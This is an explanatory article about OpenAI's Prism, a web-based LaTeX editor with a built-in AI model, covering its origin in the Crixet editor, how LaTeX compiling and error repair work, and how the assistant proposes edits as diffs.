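# OpenAI's Prism: its features, its origin in Crixet, and its free-use plan

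## What Prism is and the way of writing papers it set out to change

Prism is a web-based workspace for writing scientific papers, with an AI model inside the editor. OpenAI bought Crixet, a small online editor, rebuilt it as Prism, and launched it on 27 January 2026, free to anyone with a personal ChatGPT account. Prism is still running in December 2026 but closes on 1 January 2027, according to a Japanese trade-press report, 窓の杜's *OpenAI、科学論文執筆環境「Prism」を2027年1月1日で終了* (2026).

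OpenAI's launch announcement, *Introducing Prism* (2026), promised drafting, revision, literature search, citations, figures and live work with co-authors in one place. Prism used GPT-5.2, then OpenAI's most advanced model for mathematical and scientific reasoning. OpenAI has since released stronger models, including GPT-6 Astra, which it now offers to researchers in *Accelerating scientific discovery*.

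Prism is a LaTeX editor, and the case for building it starts with what it is like to write in LaTeX.

### LaTeX, from source to page

In Microsoft Word the author sees the finished page while typing. In LaTeX, a typesetting language, the author writes plain text with commands mixed in, then runs a program that turns the text into a PDF. Running that program is called compiling. Four lines of source might look like this:

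```latex
\section{Results}
A body at rest has energy
\begin{equation} E = mc^2 \label{rest} \end{equation}
Equation~\ref{rest} goes back to \cite{einstein1905}.
```

In a journal that cites by author and year, they come out roughly as follows, with the equation centred and its number at the right margin:

> **1 Results**
>
> A body at rest has energy
>
> *E* = *mc*² (1)
>
> Equation 1 goes back to Einstein (1905).

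LaTeX counts sections and equations itself, so the author typed neither of the numbers. The `\label` command gives the equation a private name, and `\ref` prints whatever number that equation currently has. If the author later puts another equation in front, this one becomes number 2, and the sentence that mentions it updates when the author recompiles, which saves a lot of renumbering in a paper with eighty equations.

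The `\cite` command depends on a BibTeX file, a separate text file ending in .bib. The file has one record for each work, containing a short key (here `einstein1905`) and the work's author, title, journal and year. LaTeX finds the record by its key, prints the citation in the journal's style and builds the bibliography at the end of the paper. This process doesn't check whether the record is true, so a reference to a paper that does not exist is formatted like any other.

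Source text, BibTeX file, images and the journal's style files together make up a project.

Donald Knuth developed TeX, the core of the system, in the late 1970s, and Leslie Lamport soon added the standard set of commands that became LaTeX. Pepe, Cantiello and Nicholson (2017) recall in *The arXiv of the future will not look like the arXiv* that before TeX, many researchers relied on secretaries or typists, then photocopied their papers and sent them by post. A TeX file was small enough to email, and the recipient could compile it. Physicists and mathematicians adopted TeX because their papers are full of equations, and they still find nothing better for complex notation.

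Besides its handling of equations, LaTeX has other attractions. *How to plan your astronomy research paper in ten steps*, a 2022 guide for new authors, notes that it is free, works in plain text and handles non-Latin scripts well. Most journals also supply their own package of LaTeX commands, so a draft has the journal's look from the start. The guide tells authors never to type references by hand, because doing so introduces errors into the literature, and recommends even a simple .bib file as a start.

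The drawback of LaTeX is the time it takes. Pepe and colleagues call the learning curve steep and the way of working foreign to anyone who has never programmed. One forgotten brace can stop a document from compiling, or produce an error message some distance from the actual mistake. Diagrams take even more work. The usual tool is TikZ, a LaTeX package that draws from written commands. For example, `\draw[->] (0,0) -- (2,0);` gives a horizontal arrow two centimetres long. A drawing that takes half a minute on a whiteboard becomes a page of coordinates, arrows and labels, and the author has to compile the document to check their placement. Latent Space's launch-day podcast *Prism* (2026), an interview with two of the people behind the product, turned within minutes to the hours that graduate students lose lining up diagrams.

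Whether LaTeX is slow overall is disputed. In one experiment, 40 researchers prepared set texts in either Word or LaTeX. The LaTeX users were slower and made more errors, yet they more often said they enjoyed their software. Wilke (2014), in *Post-publication review of the PLOS ONE paper comparing MS Word and LaTeX*, suggested that they enjoy it because LaTeX, though sometimes cumbersome, behaves consistently once an author has worked out how it handles something. The experiment also had people copy finished texts, whereas real papers go through months of reordering, when automatic numbering is useful. The result is therefore fair evidence that typing in LaTeX is slow, but only weak evidence about writing a whole paper in it.

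### Who writes in LaTeX

Far fewer scientists rely on LaTeX than Engadget's *OpenAI releases Prism, a Claude Code-like app for scientific research* claimed on launch day, when it said that "nearly the entire scientific community" does.

Pepe and colleagues estimated that around 18% of scholarly articles are written in LaTeX. They multiplied the number of articles published in 2014 in each field where LaTeX is common by the share written in LaTeX, which was 92% in mathematics and statistics, 60% in physics and astronomy, and 45% in computer science. That gives about 419,000 articles out of 2.25 million. The estimate is rough because the shares date from 2009 and every other field is counted as zero, which is too low for engineering at least. The three researchers also worked for Authorea, a rival writing platform with an interest in showing that LaTeX serves a minority. But even if the true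 share were twice as high, most articles would still not be written in LaTeX.

*A Survey of User Expectations and Tool Limitations in Collaborative Scientific Authoring* (2018) also found that more respondents had used desktop Word for scientific writing (182) than TeX or LaTeX (93). Google Docs was the most popular web-based tool. That fits poorly with what Victor Powell, who built Crixet and led the product at OpenAI, told the podcast's listeners when explaining LaTeX, which was that a scientist writing a paper is probably not using Google Docs.

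Nearly all mathematicians write their papers in LaTeX, but most biologists and physicians have never needed it, so a LaTeX editor, however good, was of little use to them. People in AI can easily overestimate how widely LaTeX is used, because the papers they read and write are on arXiv, the free online repository where physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists post their work before peer review, and the vast majority of papers there are in LaTeX.

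### The tools on the desk in 2025

For those who did use LaTeX, the usual editor was Overleaf, a website where several people can edit the same source and compile it without installing anything. Seah (2026), in *Goodbye to Overleaf?*, writing as a librarian at Singapore Management University, describes it as the predominant platform and credits part of its hold to its connections with other research software, such as the code-hosting site GitHub and the reference manager Zotero. (A reference manager is a program that stores the papers a researcher has collected and can export their records as a BibTeX file.)

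Not everybody worked this way. When the University of Toronto (2022) asked its engineers about Overleaf, one doctoral student needed it for every manuscript because a supervisor and collaborators could comment and edit there. Another rarely used it, and instead wrote in VS Code, a code editor, and tracked versions with git. The choice seems to depend on how many co-authors there are and how comfortable they are with programmers' tools.

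By 2025 many researchers had a chatbot open as well. Suppose an author wants to tighten a paragraph that compares a new result with an earlier paper. The earlier paper is open in a PDF viewer, its record is in the reference manager and has to get into the .bib file, and the paragraph is in Overleaf. The author copies the paragraph into ChatGPT, asks for a shorter version, pastes the answer back and compiles. Because the chatbot doesn't have the section that defines the symbols or the list of keys in the .bib file, it may rename a variable or cite a key that doesn't exist, and the author finds out only after pasting. Uploading the whole project to the chat helps, but the uploaded copy is out of date as soon as somebody edits the project.

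When OpenAI launched Prism, it described everyday research work as "fragmented across disconnected tools", with researchers moving between editors, PDFs, compilers, reference managers and chat windows, "losing context and interrupting focus". The complaint was that researchers lose time and concentration at every switch, and that a model gives worse help when it has less of the paper to work from. OpenAI's answer to both problems was to put GPT-5.2 inside the project, with access to the text, equations and references.

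OpenAI did not estimate how much time was lost, and others had already identified the problem. Crixet had its own AI assistant before OpenAI bought it. The Hong Kong University of Science and Technology Library's *Prism* noted that Overleaf had AI features too, with a daily quota for users who did not pay. The library judged that the technology was not groundbreaking but that the practical gain for LaTeX users, who could stop copying and pasting, was significant. That seems about right, because using a separate chatbot was a real nuisance and other companies were already working on the problem.

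### OpenAI for Science and the lesson from programming

OpenAI for Science released Prism. Kevin Weil, previously OpenAI's chief product officer, led the team until announcing a departure from the company in April 2026, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI’s Former Product Chief and Sora Head Leave Company* (2026). Two months before Prism's launch, Weil wrote in OpenAI's *Early experiments in accelerating science with GPT‑5* (2025) that the team aimed to speed up scientific discovery by pairing the company's strongest models with "the right tools, workflows, and collaborations". Prism was one of the tools. Most of the post concerns the models, with cases in which GPT-5 helped finish a proof or suggested a mechanism in immune cells. OpenAI also acknowledges in the post that the cases are hand-picked and that the model sometimes invents citations.

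Weil's argument for it came from software engineering. Weil told Latent Space that programmers had sped up over the previous year, partly because the models improved and partly because they were built into the code editor. Copying code back and forth between ChatGPT and the editor had already helped, but programmers gained more once the assistant could read and change the files itself. On this view, scientists were still at the copying stage. Weil predicted, as The Decoder also reported, that 2026 would be for science what 2025 had been for software engineering.

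The comparison works well for LaTeX, better than it would for Word, because a LaTeX project is a folder of plain text files that a program compiles, much like a software project. An assistant that can edit code can also edit LaTeX, and the author can review the changes line by line in the same way.

The comparison with programming breaks down when it comes to checking changes. A programmer who accepts a change can run the program and its tests, which often expose a bad change. Compiling a paper tests only the typesetting. A paper still compiles if an equation has a wrong sign or if the text credits a cited paper with a claim it never made. The author has to catch these errors by reading, so a faster editor does little to speed up the slowest part of careful writing. The benefit to science also depends on how much of the work is writing. On the podcast, Weil claimed only that hours spent typing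 up papers could go back to research, and the launch announcement likewise treated less friction in daily work as one of several ways AI might speed up discovery.

OpenAI had evidence that researchers were using its chatbot. The day before Prism's launch, Axios' *OpenAI wants to be a scientific research partner* (2026) published figures from OpenAI's report *AI as a Scientific Collaborator* (2026). Weekly ChatGPT messages on advanced topics in science and mathematics rose from 5.7 million to nearly 8.4 million over 2025, an increase of about 47%. By January 2026, nearly 1.3 million people a week were sending them, an average of six or seven messages each.

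"Advanced" here means that a message was oriented toward research and required graduate-level or research-level expertise to answer well. The definition depends only on the message, so the 1.3 million people are not all working scientists. The count comes from OpenAI's own analysis of a random sample of anonymized conversations, which outsiders cannot repeat.

The figures are weaker support for Prism in particular than they appear, because they cover every kind of scientific use. Axios took from the report that most scientists and engineers use ChatGPT for writing and communications, which would suggest demand for a writing tool, and that the smallest share use it for analysis and calculations. But the report's own text describes research tasks as clustering in coding, data analysis, mathematical reasoning and literature review, and doesn't list drafting papers. Its best evidence on writing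 is a single account, from Alex Lupsasca, a physicist who has since joined OpenAI. Lupsasca says that a project often ends with draft equations and rough text between them, and that the professor then acts as a copy editor, especially when collaborators are writing outside their first language. In Lupsasca's experience, ChatGPT saves substantial time on this editing.

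## Crixet and its purchase by OpenAI

Crixet was still a young product when OpenAI bought it. Victor Powell told Latent Space that the editor started as a personal project. Powell had left Meta around the start of 2023, about three years before Prism's launch, and looked for something to build. A LaTeX editor was one of the ideas that people understood immediately, and Powell worked on it for about a year and a half. The work began in mid-2024 if that period ran up to the launch, or somewhat earlier if it ended at the sale.

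Powell did very little to publicize Crixet, and called it "almost embarrassing" how little the company focused on anything except the product. Most of what outsiders wrote about Crixet came from people comparing it with Overleaf.

### What early users found

The most useful early account of Crixet is Mueller's (2025) thread on the LaTeX Users Group mailing list, *Anyone experienced crixet.com?* Mueller wanted an alternative to Overleaf after an outage caused serious trouble, and asked on 11 March whether anyone had tried Crixet, which was then in beta. Mueller got access within a day and reported back to the list.

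Mueller had been writing in VS Code with the commands of Vim, a text editor controlled entirely from the keyboard, and the same commands worked in Crixet. Comments and co-editing seemed much smoother than in Overleaf, and Mueller liked being able to turn the AI assistant off completely. Mueller didn't know how long Crixet would stay free, or which features would eventually cost money.

Mueller was giving first impressions and had not yet persuaded any co-authors to try the editor, so the praise for co-editing comes from somebody who had mostly used it alone. The thread is better evidence for the value of the AI off switch. Before Mueller got access, another list member, Peter Flynn, who has written a guide to LaTeX, replied by quoting the words "use AI" and declining to go further. Crixet's likeliest customers included people like Flynn, and a switch was an easy way to keep them.

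By the autumn, writers had a more practical reason to try Crixet. Beaucoral (2025), a doctoral student in economics, reported in *Are there any AlTEXnatives?* that Overleaf had cut the compile time limit for free accounts to about ten seconds. A short paper compiles well within that limit, but a thesis with a long bibliography and dozens of TikZ drawings may not, which leaves its author without a PDF. Beaucoral called Crixet a promising newcomer with live co-editing and version history, and passed on early users' reports that it gave free accounts more compile time. On the forum Hacker News, the user vitalnodo later recalled that Crixet could compile more complex documents than Overleaf and made projects easier to share, even without registration.

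This evidence doesn't show how many people used Crixet, but it suggests that they came for a less restricted alternative to Overleaf and that the AI was secondary for at least some of them. One former user in the same forum discussion had never used the AI features and still thought Crixet was a much better editor than Overleaf.

### From the browser to the server

Crixet at first compiled papers inside the user's browser, as vitalnodo recalled. Its main technical change was to move that work to servers.

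The browser version used WebAssembly, a format that lets a web page run programs written in languages such as C at close to their normal speed. The page downloads a copy of the LaTeX program, which produces the PDF on the author's own computer. According to Arxtect's *WebAssembly-Powered LaTeX Engine*, which works the same way, source files stay in the browser, compiling needs no server, and the editor works offline once the browser has stored what it needs. This approach also costs the site's operator very little. A master's student in engineering built the editor described in *TeXbrain, a LaTeX editor that runs pdfTeX in the browser via WASM* as a static website with no server program, so a thousand extra users would add almost nothing to its running costs.

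But many papers need other programs besides LaTeX. The minted package, for example, prints program code in colour. During compilation, LaTeX saves the code to a file, starts a separate Python program to colour it, and reads the result back in. A page in a browser can't start other programs on the computer, so this step fails. TeXlyre's *Interactive Demo*, a page for another in-browser editor, lists minted among the features that don't work in WebAssembly, along with SVG images and biber, a program that many newer LaTeX documents use to process the bibliography.

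Powell, posting as vicapow, explained the change in a reply to vitalnodo: supporting all of LaTeX's tools in the browser "would mean simulating an entire linux distribution". Crixet was also meant to support Beamer, the usual LaTeX package for slides, and LuaLaTeX, a version of LaTeX with a built-in scripting language, and to work on phones, which didn't have the resources to run the browser version. The reply is brief and dates from Prism's launch, but it comes from the person who built the editor.

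Package coverage was a problem too. TeX Live, the standard collection of LaTeX programs and packages, is too large to send to a browser whole. *LaTeX WebAssembly Engine Modernization*, by TeXlyre's maintainer, Abawi, explains that the editor originally depended on a WebAssembly build from 2020. Packages released after that year failed to compile, and LuaLaTeX was missing. Abawi has since used grant funding to update TeXlyre to TeX Live 2026 and add LuaLaTeX. So at least one of the obstacles Powell named could be overcome with enough engineering time. The separate helper programs are still a problem, and a small company trying to attract Overleaf users couldn't easily tell them that their existing papers might not compile.

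A server avoids all of this because it can hold a complete Linux system with every package and helper program installed. It receives the author's files, runs LaTeX, and sends back the PDF. Everybody gets the same result, including someone on an old phone. This can be faster for someone with a slow laptop, but the files have to cross the network, and the author may have to wait at busy times.

The main drawback is that the operator now pays for every compile. Overleaf's ten-second limit suggests how unwelcome that expense is when the user pays nothing. Generous free compiling attracted users to Crixet but became increasingly expensive. OpenAI could absorb the expense much more easily, and a commenter in the same discussion called it "a fraction of a drop in the bucket" next to the company's total computing needs. The same commenter hesitated to rely on Prism, unsure that it would still exist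 in a couple of years, and it will have lasted a little over eleven months by the time it closes.

Authors also gave up some privacy. heise's launch report, *Prism* (2026), told readers to assume that OpenAI could view all content, since everything ran in the cloud. When a commenter in the wider Hacker News discussion of the launch worried about OpenAI taking in unpublished research, Powell answered that users had full control over whether their data helped to improve the company's models. That assurance covers only training, and a user who opts out still sends the files to OpenAI's servers. In-browser compiling would have done less to protect projects with several authors, because online collaboration normally passes the text through a server anyway so that everyone can see the same version. Authors working alone therefore lost the most from the change.

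### How the deal came about

Explaining the purchase to Latent Space on launch day, Kevin Weil said OpenAI's science team wanted its models inside the tools scientists already used, and writing and publishing papers was one obvious place to start. He said he looked at the available tools and found that little had changed since he was in graduate school.

Then Weil came across a mention of Crixet on Reddit, possibly in the forum for LaTeX users. Crixet's site gave no obvious clue to who was behind it, and Weil assumed the company was hiding. After some searching, Weil found Powell on Twitter and sent a message with a phone number, not really expecting an answer. They talked by phone, then by video, and eventually met in San Francisco.

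Powell had never heard the full story until Weil told it on the podcast. When the host suggested finding the Reddit user and thanking them, somebody replied that it "might have been me". One machine-made transcript gives the line to Powell and another transcript of the interview gives it to the host. It makes much more sense coming from Powell, since the founder of a little-known editor is the likeliest person to have been mentioning it on Reddit. (The transcripts also write the company's name as "Cricket", as do Latent Space's own show notes in two places.)

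The date of the purchase is unclear. Engadget reported on 27 January 2026 that OpenAI was announcing the acquisition that day, but the sale must have happened some time earlier. OpenAI wrote that it had acquired Crixet "and has since evolved" it into Prism. By then the new product was ready, with a different AI model, and Powell was already leading it as an OpenAI employee.

The date of the sale is unknown. Beaucoral's guide from October 2025 presents Crixet as a newcomer and doesn't mention OpenAI. This could be because the sale took place in the last months of the year, or because it took place earlier and both companies were keeping it quiet.

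The law firm Proskauer (2026) announced on 30 July that it had advised Crixet on its acquisition by OpenAI. The notice gives no closing date, and the deal can't have been made on 30 July because Prism had already been running for six months. The notice names six lawyers, including specialists in acquisitions, technology and tax. This suggests a negotiated sale, since a company that only wanted Powell could have made a job offer.

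It also doesn't give a price or the number of people who moved, and neither does OpenAI's launch announcement. Powell probably didn't come alone, since Weil spoke of having "you guys" at OpenAI and Latent Space's show notes say that Weil brought in the team. OpenAI normally keeps the price of a small acquisition private. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Acquires AI Startup Founded by Former Apple Employees* (2025) reports that the terms were also secret when OpenAI bought Software Applications, a startup making an AI interface for Mac computers, in October 2025. Roughly a dozen people were known to be joining OpenAI in that deal, but there is no public headcount for Crixet.

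### What carried over into Prism

OpenAI kept Crixet's editor and replaced its assistant. Crixet already had LaTeX editing, comments, live co-editing and compiling on servers, and these formed the base of Prism. According to Latent Space's show notes, Prism's editing window at launch used Monaco, the text-editing component that Microsoft also uses in VS Code. Crixet probably already used Monaco in March 2025, which would help explain why Mueller could move over from VS Code so easily.

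Crixet's own assistant was an agent called Chirp, which GPT-5.2 Thinking replaced in Prism, according to Engadget. Almost nothing is on record about how good Chirp was or which model it ran on, so it is hard to say how much authors gained from the change. Crixet had offered AI since at least the March beta, although heise's summary, in which OpenAI bought Crixet, renamed it and added AI functions, could give the impression that it had none before the purchase.

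Some existing users lost things they valued. OpenAI stopped offering Crixet separately, so anyone who preferred the old version had to accept Prism or leave. Prism required a ChatGPT account, whereas people had been able to share Crixet projects without registering. vitalnodo understood that users would no longer be able to disable the AI. OpenAI's launch announcement doesn't mention an off switch, but it says that the model edits the document when the author requests it, so a person who disliked AI could presumably leave the chat box alone. The former user who had ignored Chirp, and had since moved to a newer typesetting language called Typst, was sorry to see AI "forced on all Crixet users".

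### Why OpenAI bought an editor

OpenAI said it bought Crixet for "a strong base of a mature writing and collaboration environment" to which it could add AI. Crixet was less mature than this suggests. It had been in beta less than a year before, and on Prism's launch day a Hacker News user reported being able to open a comment but not close or edit it. Another called Prism a very basic alternative to Overleaf with few of its features. Powell replied that the interface was minimal but the AI capabilities were extensive.

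The more modest argument, that buying Crixet saved OpenAI time, holds up well. Even without AI, an online LaTeX editor needs servers that can compile whatever people upload and a way for several authors to type in the same file without overwriting one another. Crixet had already built both, and had already spent time on a browser-based design that didn't suit its purposes. OpenAI could have hired engineers to do the same work, but it would have taken months, a long delay given Weil's hopes for AI in science in 2026. In the vitalnodo thread, another developer told Powell that they and their colleagues had spent eight months on nearly the same product and might now have to abandon it.

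It is less clear whether OpenAI needed an online editor. It already had Codex, its coding agent, and a LaTeX project is a folder of text files. The user who found Prism basic said that it couldn't compete with writing in VS Code, sharing files through GitHub and getting help from Codex or Anthropic's Claude Code. Powell agreed that such a setup can work for people who know the tools, but argued that most researchers don't want to learn them. Powell wrote that "you shouldn't have to become a full stack software engineer" to write a paper. This is a fair description of many academics, and several people in the discussion said that their colleagues used Overleaf for that reason. But the argument supports any simple online editor, and most of those colleagues already had one.

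OpenAI could also have tried to work with Overleaf. *Prism: OpenAI's Play for Scientific Cognition*, a Substack essay from the time of the launch, raises that possibility but argues that OpenAI mainly wanted data on the writing process. Finished papers are easy to find on arXiv, while an editor would let the company see how papers are written, including which suggestions authors accept and reject. Such records would probably be useful for training a model. But the essay infers this motive without a statement or document from OpenAI to support it, and OpenAI's later decisions fit it poorly. The company moved the Prism team into its Codex group and set a closing date less than a year after launch, which would be an odd way to treat a product bought mainly for its data.

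The simpler explanation is that Weil wanted a LaTeX editor quickly and found a small one whose founder was willing to sell. No one can judge whether it was a good purchase without knowing the price. Powell joined OpenAI as part of the deal and went on to lead the product, which may have been worth as much to OpenAI as the code.

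## Editing and compiling a LaTeX project

In its February 2026 review, the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology Library assumed that most people trying Prism would already be working on a paper. These users first had to import it. To move it from Overleaf, they clicked the download icon beside the project's name, which saved the whole project as a .zip file, then opened Prism's Import menu and selected that file.

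The late May 2026 version of OpenAI's help page *Troubleshooting and Getting Help in Prism* describes two other ways to create a project from existing files: importing a folder from the user's computer, or dragging a folder or .zip file onto the list of projects. Prism unpacked the files and opened them as a new project. If the upload got stuck, OpenAI advised trying again and then sending the file to its support staff.

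An author with nothing written could start from a simple built-in template. Prism had no gallery of journal templates, although Seah noted that the assistant would write a template on request. For a real submission, importing the journal's own files was surely safer than having the assistant imitate them.

### The editing screen

In the launch-day demonstration for Latent Space, Prism showed the LaTeX source on the left and the finished PDF on the right, with a list of project files and a box for the AI assistant at the bottom. Compiling was manual, but authors could switch on automatic compiling.

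The source and the preview also stayed matched when the presenter highlighted a passage. LaTeX editors usually do this with SyncTeX. As LaTeX builds the PDF, it writes a file recording which source line produced each part of the page. The editor uses this file to jump from a sentence the author clicks in the PDF to its line in the source, or from the source to the PDF. OpenAI's help page doesn't describe Prism's method, but SyncTeX comes with the standard LaTeX programs, so Prism probably used it. LaTeX updates the file only when it compiles the project, so the match can become inaccurate as the author types.

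In the OpenAI forum post *Prism-style LaTeX/scientific writing workflow is painful in Codex CLI*, a Linux user who had just learned of the plan to close Prism called its built-in LaTeX rendering "incredibly useful". According to a list in the post, which the user credits to ChatGPT, the command-line version of Codex lacks features such as live PDF preview and navigation between compile errors.

Prism had no visual editor like Overleaf's, which shows italics as italics and looks more like a word processor, and no palette of symbols to click on. That would rule it out for some people. One commenter in the vitalnodo thread was happy to write code in plain text but couldn't write prose that way, and relied on Overleaf's visual editor. At launch the LaTeX code filled half of Prism's screen, though Kevin Weil suggested during the demonstration that it might fade into the background over time as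 authors talked to the assistant about the paper.

### Why LaTeX reads a paper several times

LaTeX reads a source file from top to bottom, so it needs a second pass to fill in references to anything later in the paper. If the introduction contains `Section~\ref{results}`, LaTeX has no section number to print on the first pass and puts two question marks there. When it later reaches `\label{results}` in section 4, it writes that number to an auxiliary (.aux) file. On the second pass, it reads the .aux file first and can print "Section 4" in the introduction.

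Citations take one pass more, because a separate program, also called BibTeX, has to build the bibliography in between. In a journal with numbered references, the full sequence looks like this:

| Step | What happens | What the PDF shows |
|---|---|---|
| LaTeX, first pass | LaTeX saves the section numbers and the keys of the cited works | "Section ??" and "[?]" |
| BibTeX | BibTeX finds those works in the .bib file and writes a formatted bibliography to a .bbl file | No new PDF |
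| LaTeX, second pass | LaTeX fills in the section numbers, adds the bibliography and saves the number of each entry | "Section 4" and "[?]" |
| LaTeX, third pass | LaTeX fills in the citation numbers | "Section 4" and "[7]" |

A table of contents works in a similar way, through a .toc file. It can need another pass, since adding the contents page may push every later page back by one. Online editors normally run the whole sequence after one press of the compile button.

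The auxiliary files can also cause errors. If an author stops using a package but the .aux file from the last compile still contains one of its commands, the next compile can fail on a command that no longer appears in the paper. This is confusing for anyone who doesn't know about the .aux file. Deleting the auxiliary files and recompiling fixes the problem. In Prism, reloading the web page did this.

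### Tracing an error to its source

Prism put red and yellow markers in the margin beside lines with errors and warnings. ShareLaTeX, an editor that has since merged with Overleaf, explained the difference in *Tips and Tricks for Troubleshooting LaTeX*. A warning usually means LaTeX found something unusual and adjusted for it, so the author can often ignore it. An error generally stops the document from compiling properly. One frequent warning, "Overfull \hbox", means a line of text is too wide for its space. OpenAI told authors not to worry about it if the PDF looked acceptable.

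When a compile failed, Prism showed the compile log, LaTeX's running record of the job, where the PDF would have been. OpenAI told authors to concentrate on the first error in it. This short paper, which has one line missing, shows why:

```latex
\documentclass{article}
\begin{document}
\begin{abstract}
We measured two properties:
\begin{itemize}
  \item the mass
  \item the charge
\end{abstract}
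Both agree with theory.
\end{document}
```

LaTeX reports two errors (shortened here):

```
! LaTeX Error: \begin{itemize} on input line 5 ended by \end{abstract}.
l.8 \end{abstract}

! LaTeX Error: \begin{abstract} on input line 3 ended by \end{document}.
l.10 \end{document}
```

The missing line is `\end{itemize}`, which belongs after the second item because the list has to end before the abstract that contains it. When LaTeX reaches `\end{abstract}` on line 8, the list is still open, so LaTeX prints the first message and uses that command to close the list. This leaves the abstract open, so LaTeX prints a second message at the end of the document, even though the author wrote `\end{abstract}`.

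An author who started with the second message might add another `\end{abstract}` near the bottom. That would remove the second message but not the first, and the rest of the paper would appear in the abstract's small type. Adding `\end{itemize}` after line 7 removes both messages. The first message shows that the list opens on line 5 and that LaTeX detects the error on line 8, so the missing command belongs between those lines.

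In Prism, the author could ask the assistant to fix compilation errors. Clicking an error marker showed the details, and the author could then request a fix for that error alone. The assistant read the lines involved, explained the problem and proposed an edit, with buttons to keep or undo it. The author then recompiled to check the fix. A vague request such as "My document isn't compiling" also worked, but giving the assistant the first error message was quicker because it would otherwise ask questions first.

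If that failed, OpenAI recommended undoing the latest change, or cutting the paper down until it compiled. The usual way to cut a line is to put a percent sign in front of it, which makes LaTeX skip it. Authors could avoid much of this searching by compiling often, because the mistake is then almost certainly in something they changed since the last successful compile.

### How well the repairs worked

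The Hong Kong library found that errors were common after an import. In its example, the compiled PDF of a project imported from Overleaf was missing some figures. The reviewer opened the list of alerts under "Tools" and clicked "Fix with AI", which restored the figures within seconds.

Mulvany (2026), who works on academic publishing systems, describes a harder test in *OpenAI PRISM*: uploading a master's thesis on supernovae that was many years old and missing some files. The thesis compiled after the assistant fixed the initial errors, and Mulvany called Prism fast and well designed. This is a good result for such an old project, but it would mean more if Mulvany had described the fixes, because deleting the line that loads a missing file also lets a thesis compile.

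Seah had more trouble, mostly with code that the assistant had written. Given a screenshot of a 3D plot, the assistant correctly added the package that the plot needed, but the result didn't compile. After some trial and error, Seah got it working by changing the colour scheme from "jet" to "cool". "Jet" is also a valid setting, and Seah never found out why the change was needed. Seah then asked the assistant twice to move a label in a diagram, but the code failed both times, so Seah changed the coordinates by hand. Seah concluded that authors still needed to know how to troubleshoot LaTeX. This is a drawback for beginners, who have the most to gain from an assistant.

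These accounts come from three people working on a handful of projects, so they can't establish a success rate. They suggest the assistant was better at fixing familiar problems, such as a missing figure, than at getting its own drawings to compile.

OpenAI soon tried to fix that weakness. On 4 March 2026 it added Codex to Prism and upgraded the model to GPT-5.3, according to Neowin's *OpenAI's Prism update adds Codex CLI for end-to-end research automation* (2026). The assistant could now repeatedly compile a project, inspect the output and revise its work, so the author no longer had to compile after each fix and report the next error. In principle, this should catch code that doesn't compile before the author sees it. Seah's review came out eight days later but lists the model as GPT-5.2, so its tests may well predate the update.

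Overleaf has a similar repair tool that also runs on OpenAI's technology. According to Overleaf's *Error Assist*, the tool sends the model the error message, the relevant lines of code and a list of the project's file names. That would be enough to fix a missing `\end{itemize}`. Prism's assistant had access to the whole project, which should help more when the cause is in a different file, such as when two style files define the same command. Overleaf warns that AI can misinterpret custom or specialised LaTeX, and Prism's assistant probably can too.

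### Packages, image paths and slow builds

On its help page of May 2026, OpenAI said Prism supported "many commonly used LaTeX packages" but that rare, outdated or unmaintained ones might cause errors. The page didn't list the supported packages, so an author with an unusual one had to import the paper to find out whether it worked. In LaTeX generally, copying a missing package's files into the project is often enough, because LaTeX looks there too. This doesn't help if the package depends on a separate program that the server lacks, although Crixet had moved compiling out of the browser partly to support more of those programs.

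Images were another source of trouble. According to the same page, the path to an image had to start from the folder of the .tex file that used it. LaTeX normally starts from the folder where the program is running, which is usually the one with the main file. Suppose `methods.tex` is in a subfolder called `chapters`, and `setup.png` is in the project's top folder beside the main file. Ordinary LaTeX would find the image with the first of these lines, while OpenAI's advice was to write the second:

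```latex
\includegraphics{setup.png}
\includegraphics{../setup.png}
```

The two dots mean "go up one folder". This difference may explain why some figures disappeared after an import, although the Hong Kong library didn't report the cause in its example. It could also cause problems for anyone leaving Prism, because a path corrected for Prism might not work in the next editor.

OpenAI's product page advertised "unlimited compile time" and "unlimited compile speed". With unlimited compile time, OpenAI promised that Prism wouldn't stop a long compile after a set number of seconds, as Overleaf does. Unlimited speed is impossible, so OpenAI presumably meant that it didn't deliberately slow anyone down. Neither library timed a compile, and Mulvany's "fast" is an impression, so it is hard to say how Prism's speed compared with Overleaf's.

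Having no time limit helps greatly with a long thesis, but some errors, such as a command defined in terms of itself, can keep LaTeX running forever. For compiles that are extremely slow or don't end, OpenAI's help page recommends commenting out whole sections, then smaller parts, until the paper compiles and the author can find the line responsible. Large images are worth checking early, since ShareLaTeX's *Fixing and preventing compile timeouts* names them as a cause of slow compiles. It suggests compiling in draft mode to see whether they are the problem.

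### No Git, and how to get a project out

As of May 2026, Prism couldn't connect to Git, which many programmers and some scientists use to record versions of their files and sync them between computers. OpenAI called the connection a "high-priority upcoming development project". Without it, anyone using both Prism and an editor such as VS Code had to transfer .zip files between them and remember which copy was newer.

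The lack of a Git connection was a significant limitation. Mulvany's main reservation was that using Prism meant working "over there", on OpenAI's site, when most productive researchers had spent years setting up their own workspace. Mulvany thought it would be easier to bring the model to that workspace than to persuade people to move. A Git connection would have been a reasonable compromise, since researchers could have kept their own tools and used Prism when they needed it.

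窓の杜 reported that OpenAI will delete Prism's data after the service closes on 1 January 2027, so anyone with a paper in Prism needs to export it soon. To do this, the author clicks on the project's name, chooses Export, and waits a few seconds for the connection to the server. The project is then saved as a .zip file. As of May 2026 this file didn't include comments, so authors should copy any they want to keep.

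Most exported papers should fit within Overleaf's limits, which *Uploading a project* lists as 50 MB for the .zip file, 2,000 files per project and 7 MB of editable text. If the .zip file is too big, the author can upload part of the project and add the remaining files by hand. It makes sense to compile the exported copy in the new editor before January, while the original is still in Prism for comparison.

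## How GPT-5.2 drafts and revises prose and equations

OpenAI put GPT-5.2 inside Prism's editor for work that requires knowing what a paper is about, such as shortening an argument without changing its meaning or applying new notation throughout forty pages of equations. Fixing a missing `\end{itemize}` takes little of that knowledge.

### From a request to an accepted edit

The author typed a request into the box at the bottom of the screen, for example to proofread the introduction. Prism sent the request to GPT-5.2 along with material from the project, and the model proposed changes at the relevant places in the source. Latent Space's recording shows the editor displaying these proposals as a diff, with the text to be removed in red and its replacement in green. The author then kept or undid each change and compiled the paper to see the result.

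Suppose an author asks for a shorter version of a sentence about an experiment. The diff might look like this (the example is invented):

```diff
- Our data are consistent with a decay time of about 3 ms,
- although we excluded the two coldest samples.
+ Our data confirm a decay time of 3 ms.
```

The new sentence is shorter and reads better, but it turns a cautious finding into a firm one and drops the exclusion, which readers need to know about. An author who reads the red lines will notice both changes. Someone who gets the new sentence from a separate chatbot has to find the old one and compare them, which is easy to skip when there are thirty sentences to check.

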